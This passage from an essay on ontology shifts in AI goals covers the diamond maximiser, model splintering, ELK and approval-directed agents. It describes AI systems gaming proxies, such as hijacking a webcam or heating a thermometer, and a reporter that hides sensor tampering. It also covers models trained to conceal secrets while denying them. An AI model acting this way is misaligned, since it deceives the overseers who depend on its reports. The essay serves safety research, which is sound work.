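where B, W and L are each 1 if the atom has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. A carbon-12 atom scores 1 whatever the weights are. A carbon-13 atom scores α + γ, and a carbon-14 atom scores only α. Every choice of weights fits the old goal equally well, so the goal has splintered, as the reward did in the room with cold walls.

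Learning more physics won't settle which weights the agent should use, because two agents can agree about every neutron in the universe while one sets α to 1 and the other sets it to 0.5. Arbital concludes that rebinding a goal in such a case means answering a value-laden question. It suggests separating this question from the rest of the problem, for instance by first attaching the goal to "at least carbon-12" and then looking for borderline cases to ask about.

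### Chimpanzees and persons

Arbital compares the question of whether carbon-14 counts as carbon to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning something we should care about a great deal. People are used to valuing whole human minds. Once they think of a mind as having parts, they can describe an animal that has some of the parts and lacks others. Arbital describes chimpanzees as able to plan and feel empathy, but with a smaller frontal cortex than humans and no language in which phrases nest inside other phrases. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities has to draw a boundary that decides whether chimpanzees count, perhaps without anyone noticing.

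Arbital calls the two cases exactly analogous, but people can draw on other values. They care about suffering and fairness, so they can ask whether chimpanzees suffer and whether it is fair to ignore them. The diamond maximiser cares only about diamond, so it has no other value to help it choose when that concept splits.

### One decision under several rules

Suppose the maximiser can make either 100 tonnes of carbon-12 diamond or 120 tonnes of carbon-14 diamond. "Diamond" could mean carbon-12 diamond only, or diamond made from any carbon isotope. The table shows what each option is worth under different rules, in tonnes of carbon-12 diamond.

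| Rule | 100 tonnes of carbon-12 | 120 tonnes of carbon-14 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only what fits every candidate | 100 | 0 | Carbon-12 |
| Count anything that fits at least one | 100 | 120 | Carbon-14 |
| Weight by similarity, using the three features equally | 100 | 40 | Carbon-12 |
| Weight by similarity, using particles in the nucleus | 100 | 103 | Carbon-14 |
| Weight by a 70 per cent probability that any isotope counts | 100 | 84 | Carbon-12 |
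| Ask | 100 | 120 or 0 | Depends on the answer |

An agent that counts only what fits every candidate will never use its resources on something worthless. But the more candidates there are, the less they tend to have in common, and they may have nothing in common. The rule can also be dangerous when the goal is a prohibition. An agent told not to harm persons could freely harm chimpanzees if it counted only the beings that every definition of "person" includes.

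A better cautious rule is to give each outcome the lowest score it gets under any candidate. If a plan harms ten chimpanzees, it scores 0 under a narrow definition of "person" and −10 under a wide one, so the agent uses −10. The carbon-14 diamond's lowest score is 0. The rule therefore protects chimpanzees and gives no credit for carbon-14 diamonds.

Counting anything that fits at least one candidate has the opposite fault. It rewards the agent for finding whichever meaning is easiest to satisfy.

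The result of weighting by similarity depends on how one measures similarity. Counting features gives carbon-14 a weight of a third, because it has one of the three features in the formula. Counting particles gives it a weight of 0.86, because 12 of the 14 particles in its nucleus match those of carbon-12. The decision changes at a weight of five sixths (about 0.83), so the two measures lead to different decisions, and nothing in physics favours either one.

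Weighting by probability uses the same arithmetic as weighting by similarity, but the weight means something different. A similarity of 0.7 would make a tonne of carbon-14 diamond worth 0.7 tonnes of the ordinary kind, and no further information would change that. With a probability of 0.7, it is worth either a whole tonne or nothing, and someone may know which. Suppose an agent can make either 120 tonnes of carbon-14 diamond or 100 tonnes of ordinary diamond. If it can find out whether carbon-14 diamond counts, it expects 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 100 = 114 tonnes, compared with 100 if it has to guess. It should therefore ask unless asking means giving up more than 14 tonnes of diamond.

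"Amount" also has two successors, number of atoms and weight. Arbital's goal is a number of atoms, which in the old model was always proportional to weight. Because carbon-14 atoms are heavier, 120 tonnes of them contain only about 3 per cent more atoms than 100 tonnes of carbon-12. A maximiser that counts atoms should therefore choose carbon-14 only if it is at least 97 per cent sure that any isotope satisfies the goal.

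The carbon-14 diamond loses that small lead after about 46 years. An atom counts only if it is bonded to four other carbon atoms, so each one that turns into nitrogen can reduce the total by five. If the agent wants as much diamond as possible a century from now, carbon-12 is the better choice under both meanings of "diamond", so the agent doesn't have to choose between the meanings.

### Armstrong's model splintering

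Armstrong calls the general problem *model splintering*. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a change in conditions large enough to make previously valid definitions and concepts invalid. One of Armstrong's examples is honour, which has meant reputation, chastity, generosity of spirit and readiness for revenge. People in societies that prized honour would probably have thought of it as one thing. Armstrong wonders how badly things would have gone if Homer had programmed an AI to increase it. He expects happiness to split too, for instance if minds without continuous experience one day exist.

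Armstrong calls the remedy *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept from one model of the world to another. Sometimes this is trivial. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he gives the example of a car painted a slightly different colour, which is obviously still a car. But he says it can be really unclear what to do after an extreme change of ontology.

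For such cases, Armstrong wants an agent to become more cautious as the natural translations of its goal diverge. It could ask a person, or judge each action by the lowest score any of the translations gives it. It could also try to keep the world in a state where the translations agree. The diamond maximiser would then go on making carbon-12 diamond and leave carbon-14 alone.

Armstrong also proposes preserving features that never varied in the original examples. Suppose an AI learns to tell happy humans from sad ones. All its examples are human, so being human makes no difference to the labels, and the AI might replace everyone with cheerful robots. He suggests penalising outcomes unlike anything in the examples. This would count against carbon-14, since every diamond the maximiser had seen was stable. But a strict penalty would also count against anything that happens after training ends,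 so someone has to list the features that are free to change, which brings back the original problem of deciding which features matter.

Armstrong also warns that a series of small extensions can hide a choice. For example, an agent that knows carbon only by how it bonds will count carbon-14 as carbon, because its model can't distinguish the two. When it later learns about neutrons, it keeps counting carbon-14. It never notices that there were two candidate definitions, "bonds like carbon" and "weighs 12 units", and that both fitted the diamonds it started with. An agent should therefore compare each new model with its original examples, not with its most recent version of the goal.

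None of this helps if the agent doesn't notice that a case is unusual. In *Value generalisation 2* (2026), Armstrong reports giving the language model Claude 5 Fable a puzzle in which a scientist defines humans as upright creatures without natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this one, being small, pale and a bit stupid, isn't human. Claude answered that the fellow was human. It mentioned Diogenes, who mocked a similar definition by producing a plucked chicken, but didn't consider that the fellow might be a chicken. Armstrong admits that the wording was misleading, so the example is weak evidence about the model's general ability.

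### Experiments on finding and choosing candidates

Researchers have built programs that search for candidate successors automatically. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman trained an image classifier on tanks photographed on bright days and forests photographed on dark ones. It sorted these pictures perfectly by their brightness, then failed on new pictures in which brightness was a poorer guide. Their program used the new pictures, without labels, to produce a second classifier, then picked out the pictures on which the two classifiers disagreed most. A person needed to look at only two of these to tell which classifier was detecting tanks.

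*Agree to Disagree* (2022) trains models to give the same answers on the labelled data and different answers on new data. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) similarly tries to make its classifiers' answers on new data statistically independent. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found that such methods are highly sensitive to how the new data are distributed.

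Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, explain why. Independence is the right aim if the true candidates disagree on about half the new cases, and complete disagreement is right only if they disagree on all of them. Their method, ACE, finds the new cases on which its classifiers are already most likely to disagree and trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently on those cases. The user only has to set a minimum rate of disagreement. They tested ACE on six collections of images and text in which the true rate of disagreement ranged from 10 to 100 per cent. With the minimum set at 50 per cent, ACE beat the other methods whenever the true rate was at least that high, but did poorly when the true rate was lower.

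In one of their tests, each picture showed a land bird or a water bird in front of land or water, and in training the bird usually matched the background. The labels described only the bird. One ACE classifier identified the bird correctly in 92.8 per cent of new pictures, compared with 84.7 per cent for an ordinary classifier. The other had learned to identify the background, with 90.7 per cent accuracy. But the researchers used the correct answers to tell which classifier was which, and an agent in a new situation could not do that.

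Another test, closer to the diamond maximiser's problem, required a model to tell whether a diamond was still in a vault or someone had tampered with the sensors that reported it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best method scored 0.985 and ACE came within about 0.01 of it. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers can also learn to disagree about something irrelevant, in which case the intended concept may not be among the candidates.

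Armstrong and colleagues tested what an agent should do once it has its candidates. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. They then moved the coin to random places in 50,000 new levels. A program that only moved right still got the coin in 55.50 per cent of them, because the coin was often in its path. An agent with ordinary training got the coin in 59.13 per cent and would run straight past it in others.

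The ACE agent explored 50 levels with the coin in new places, without receiving any reward, and produced two candidate goals that corresponded to the coin and the right-hand end. It got the coin in 65.42 per cent of levels when it pursued the average of the two goals, and in 71.70 per cent when a person chose between them by looking at two pictures. In this case, choosing one goal was clearly better than mixing them, as Arbital's account would predict. But it is hard to tell how many of the remaining failures were due to a lack of skill, because there is no result for an agent that received the true reward in the new levels.

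These experiments changed the cases the programs met but left their ontology the same. The coin and the wall were both visible in the training images. A maximiser that has no concept of neutrons can't list "has six neutrons" as a candidate, however well it compares those it has. The results therefore support Armstrong's approach once an agent has acquired the new concepts.

### Facts that could narrow the choice

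More varied examples can rule out a candidate before the agent has to choose. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of each training level. The agent then learned to go for the coin even in parts of the level where it had never seen one.

The same kind of evidence nearly settles that carbon-13 should count. About one carbon atom in a hundred is carbon-13, so a one-carat diamond contains roughly 10²⁰ of them, and anyone who learned the word "diamond" from real stones learned it from stones containing carbon-13. If the maximiser counted only carbon-12 atoms bonded to four other carbon-12 atoms, it would leave out about 5 per cent of the atoms in an ordinary diamond. Natural diamonds contain almost no carbon-14, so these examples don't show whether carbon-14 should count.

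The purpose of the request may help there. A jeweller who orders diamonds presumably doesn't want radioactive ones, while an engineer designing a battery that runs on radioactive decay might want only those. The maximiser in Arbital's example wants diamond for its own sake, so it has no further purpose to consult.

Better predictions won't determine what should replace a concept in an AI's goals. Armstrong points out in *Value generalisation 2* that we can test a model of the world against the world, but have nothing comparable to test values against. An AI might stop using the concept "human" because it can predict events better with atoms, but its goals would still need something to fill that role. Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, adds that scientists could refine the concept of heat and discard vitalism, whereas an AI told to prevent human suffering can't simply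 discard the concept of suffering. That is right about suffering but too strict as a general rule, since the servant in the sickroom could drop the concept of phlogiston and still do what the householder wanted.

Armstrong also distinguishes preferences that people have not yet expressed from preferences they don't have. If the jeweller forgot to mention radioactivity, one question will reveal the preference. But someone asked whether a mind without continuous experience could be happy may never have had a view about it. The agent would still get an answer, but the person might have made it up on the spot, and a slightly different question might have produced a different answer.

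## Goals that need no translation, and agents that ask people

Several researchers reject the assumption behind goal-translation methods that an agent must restate its goal in the terms of any deeper theory it adopts. They would attach the goal to something the new theory doesn't replace, such as a statement about diamonds or a person's judgement.

### Giving value to propositions

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, the AI researcher Abram Demski argues against what he calls *reductive utility*, the view that an agent's utility function takes a complete physical description of the universe as its input. If the agent cares about beauty or consciousness, the function has to include a way to detect them in a description of quarks. A review published with the post adds that the agent would have to change the function's input whenever it adopted a better theory of physics, which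 is how an ontological crisis begins.

Demski prefers a framework that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed. As *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* describes it, the agent assigns a probability and a desirability to every proposition it can consider, such as "It rains" or "I will pick up the pen". The agent doesn't need a list of complete worlds, and it may always be possible to add more detail to any proposition. Tables have the same standing as quarks, because the agent infers both from its experience.

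Desirabilities have to fit together. If A and B can't both be true, then

U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose a closed box contains a diamond with probability 0.3, a piece of glass with probability 0.6, and nothing with probability 0.1. If the agent gives the diamond a desirability of 10 and the glass 0, then "The box contains a stone" has a desirability of (0.3 × 10 + 0.6 × 0)/0.9, or about 3.3. The agent can work this out without any theory of what diamond is made of. If it later learns about quantum fields, it gains new propositions, but "The box contains a diamond" still has a desirability of 10.

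The reviewer agrees that the problem of ontology is real but thinks the framework offers only a hint of a solution. Someone still has to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how it updates their desirability when it observes something new. Suppose the agent learns that one diamond in ten in such boxes contains carbon-14 instead of ordinary carbon. The formula requires the average value to stay at 10. The agent could value both kinds at 10, or ordinary diamonds at 11 and the others at 1, since 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 1 is also 10. Both ways of completing the agent's preferences are coherent, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in requiring only that one could complete a partial set of preferences coherently.

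The agent also has to learn how new evidence bears on the old proposition. Jewellers test stones with a probe that measures how well they conduct heat, and a high reading used to be strong evidence of diamond. In the late 1990s jewellers began to sell moissanite, a synthetic stone that conducts heat well enough to pass the test, so the same reading became weaker evidence. Jewellers had to revise a probability without redefining "diamond", and Jeffrey's formula doesn't supply the new probability. Learning such probabilities seems easier than finding a complete translation, because the agent can learn them from experience a few at a time, but only if it keeps "diamond" among the propositions it thinks about.

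Demski's second complaint is that reductive utility usually requires that a computer be able to calculate the utility of any world. Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility for pushing a button on any day it likes, and −10 if it never does. A program that reads through a world's history will stop when it finds the push, but it will never stop in a world without one. An agent that values propositions needs only a probability that it will ever push the button. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it never will, 1/4 that it will on the first day, 1/8 on the second and so on. After three days without a push, the probability of a later one is 1/9, so the agent values its situation at about −7.8. It then pushes the button, because doing so is worth 10.

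The reviewer answers with a harder case, in which someone picks a random computer program and the button is pushed on day n if the program halts after n steps. A computer can simulate this day by day, but none can calculate the probability that the button is ever pushed. Demski admits that an agent might coherently keep believing that it will soon stop putting off the push, yet never push the button. He later explained that the post had combined several separate points, so the case for valuing propositions doesn't depend on the button example.

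### Goals about what the agent senses

A new theory of physics doesn't change which images a camera can send to an agent. A goal defined entirely over sensory input therefore survives any ontology shift, and de Blanc mentions this as a way to avoid the crisis. AIXI, for example, maximises the numbers that arrive through its reward channel. The LessWrong entry *ontology identification* also exempts agents whose goals concern only sense data from the problem.

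De Blanc nevertheless finds the approach unsatisfactory. People build agents to change something in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that change. The agent may learn to manipulate the signal. Arbital gives the example of an AIXI that wants to see pictures of diamonds. It could build a second machine to take over its webcam and show it those pictures all day.

Manipulating the proxy can also take far less energy than doing the work. Warming fifty cubic metres of air from 10 to 20 °C takes about 600,000 joules, while warming a ten-gram glass thermometer by the same amount takes fewer than 100. An agent whose goal concerns only the reading therefore has good reason to hold a match under the thermometer and leave the room cold. Its goal would still be well defined, but it was never the same as the goal of the person who wanted a warm room.

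### Goals anchored to the original concepts

An agent could instead improve its predictions freely but keep judging outcomes only in its original concepts. Dai thinks people do something like this after they learn physics. But an agent that predicts the motion of particles and values only warmth still needs a function such as T(s) to translate its predictions into warmth.

The agent could avoid this by using its old model for predictions too, at least when it evaluates plans. But then it can't recognise the value of anything the old model doesn't predict. For example, manufacturers grow diamonds from methane, but an agent whose original model treated methane and diamond as unrelated substances would expect the process to produce hot gas, and would reject it. AIXI-atomic had a worse form of this problem, because it could model the world only as classical atoms.

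More modest anchoring may work. Arbital suggests that programmers might solve the problem in software if routine updates left certain levels of the AI's model intact, or if people could read through the updates fast enough. *Ontology identification* lists the related research problem of finding a "hack" for an AI that runs on fixed algorithms and represents its knowledge in a form its programmers know in advance. It would be safer to give such an AI a goal, but only because its designers had limited how it could learn.

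### Christiano's objection

In comments on the Arbital entry, Christiano argues that the problem is an artefact of the diamond example. "Make diamonds" is so simple that it tempts people to write down a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it. He thinks this approach obviously won't work for human values, and almost as obviously won't work for diamonds. A realistic system would have to learn from experience what words refer to. Whatever process taught it what a programmer is could then teach it what a programmer is under a new physical theory. More probably, its beliefs about programmers would adjust along with its beliefs about physics. Christiano reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom independently had the same response.

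People seem to learn this way. Children learn the word "water" from taps and rain, and when they later find out that water is made of hydrogen and oxygen, nobody has to restate their desire for a drink in those terms.

But the objection assumes that the learning process taught the AI the right concept. An AI that learns from pictures people have labelled could learn "diamond" or "whatever people would label as a diamond". Both concepts apply to the same pictures as long as the labels are correct. But only the second applies to a fake that fools everybody, and an AI that understands physics better is more likely to be able to make one. The same learning process could then preserve the wrong concept through every change of theory.

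Christiano grants that there is "some real problem" in getting agents to care about the real world, and objects mainly to this way of describing it. The objection is convincing against goals that programmers hand-code into a fixed model. For learned goals, it changes the question from how to translate a concept to which concept the system has learned.

### Agents that act on a person's approval

Christiano's alternative, in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, is an agent with no goal about diamonds. It picks the action *a* with the highest V(*a*), which is how good a human operator would consider the action after reflecting on it. If the agent thought of taking the operator's brain apart to learn more about human preferences, it would expect the operator to disapprove, so it wouldn't do it.

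He thinks this requires much less of people than judging whole futures, which might last billions of years and be very strange to us. To judge an action well enough, the operator needs to know only what the agent knows. Suppose one of two boxes contains a diamond, and the agent's evidence makes it 70 per cent likely to be box A. An operator with the same evidence would approve of choosing A, and neither of them has to find out where the diamond is.

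The agent still has to find the operator in its new model. Arbital describes a hypothetical agent whose instructions define programmers as made of carbon atoms, but which finds only quantum fields in its new model. It can't ask its programmers what to do, because it no longer knows what a programmer is. *Ontology identification* warns that a botched identification could therefore disable the mechanism meant to correct mistakes. Christiano accepts that defining "the user" is closely related to ontology identification, although he would approach it differently.

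Arbital suggests that the agent might identify its programmers by a structural description, as the agents that caused its code. The designers could also define the operator as whoever types at a certain keyboard, but then the agent has a goal about sensory input again, and may obey anyone who takes the keyboard. Christiano would rather train the agent on ratings that people actually give, which avoids a formal definition. He notes that an agent might find actions whose mere description distorts the reader's judgement, and that people could reflect on each case for only a limited time, perhaps a week, with help from other AI systems.

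The regress is probably less serious than it looks, since people who learn quantum field theory can still recognize other people. An agent that has to predict what people will say and do also has good reason to keep a concept of them. Making sure that people understand the agent's questions is harder. They can't follow a plan described in terms of quantum fields, and a video of the expected result may leave out what matters.

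### What the model knows and what a person would believe

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this difficulty into a research problem for the non-profit Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, takes the camera's images and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions that lead to videos they like. Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

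The predictor presumably has to represent tampering with a camera to predict what the tampered camera will show. The proposal is to train a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People can give correct answers only in cases they understand, so the reporter has to generalise from those cases to the rest.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's model into human concepts. For example, if the predictor records what is at each position in space, the translator locates the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and videos to predict what a person who saw them would believe.

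| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | It is there | It is there |
| A thief takes it in full view of the camera | It is gone | It is gone |
| A thief takes it and leaves a perfect fake | It is gone | It is there |

Only cases like the first two can appear in the training data with reliable labels, and both reporters get them right. Labelling mistakes favour the simulator. If people mislabel 100 of 10,000 cases, a perfect translator scores 99 per cent, while a simulator that copies the mistakes scores 100 per cent.

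One remedy is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the labels. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator uses one of them. Observers who think of other weaknesses will miss the trick, so a reporter that imitates them will give the wrong answer. But a reporter that checks for all hundred would match every label and still reason only with human concepts. If the AI later exploited an effect in transistors that no human knows about, this reporter would miss it.

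People could try to learn more physics with the help of AI assistants, but an assistant able to explain everything the predictor has learned might cost far more to train than the predictor. They could also adopt whichever new model of the world predicts the videos best. That model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", and then they would have an ontological crisis of their own.

Other remedies penalise the simulator for how it works. A penalty on complexity counts against the simulator because it has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but the translator also becomes more complex as the predictor's model grows larger and further from human concepts. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A reporter could satisfy this by using the state as a source of random numbers to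 choose among the stories that fit the video.

These counterexamples show only that a method could fail. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter ordinary training would find, and they look for a method that works in the worst case. They also leave out borderline questions, such as whether something made of carbon-14 counts as a diamond. Even so, *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano had doubted that ontology identification was the right way to describe the problem, but an approach based on learning led him back to it.

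### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments mostly test whether researchers can recover knowledge that a language model has but doesn't express. Many use models deliberately trained to give wrong answers. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes how Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes on the models' middle layers could often still find the correct answer. In 2025 other researchers trained models to use a secret, such as a particular word or the user's gender, while denying that they knew it, and compared ways of extracting the secret.

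*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report the model's latent knowledge. The persona has direct access to the model's internal states, unlike the separate decoders used in earlier methods. *MechELK* (2026) locates the parts of a model that seem to carry a piece of knowledge, intervenes on them to check that they are not merely correlated with it, and then steers the model to express it. It identified latent knowledge in 78.3 per cent of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive.

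These results make it more plausible that a model contains a correct answer for a direct translator to find. But the researchers could check the answers, and a secret word or a user's gender is easy to state in human terms. The vault is a harder case because the AI may rely on concepts that the people checking its answers don't have.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) comes closer to addressing that difficulty. During training, the model is told how well informed its evaluator is, and this level varies, so that in use the model can act as it would under an ideal evaluator. The hope is that the model will extend the pattern to evaluators better informed than any it has met. But it might learn only what a very careful person would conclude, like the reporter that checked all hundred weaknesses and missed the transistors.

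A stricter test would use labels from people who lack a concept the model has. The householder in the sickroom, for instance, would judge the air by whether a candle burns in it. A small amount of carbon monoxide can kill a patient and leave the candle burning. Researchers could train a reporter on the householder's labels, attach it to a model that includes modern chemistry, and ask whether the air is safe to breathe. A direct translator would report that the gas made the air unsafe, while a human simulator would report that it was safe because the candle was still burning.
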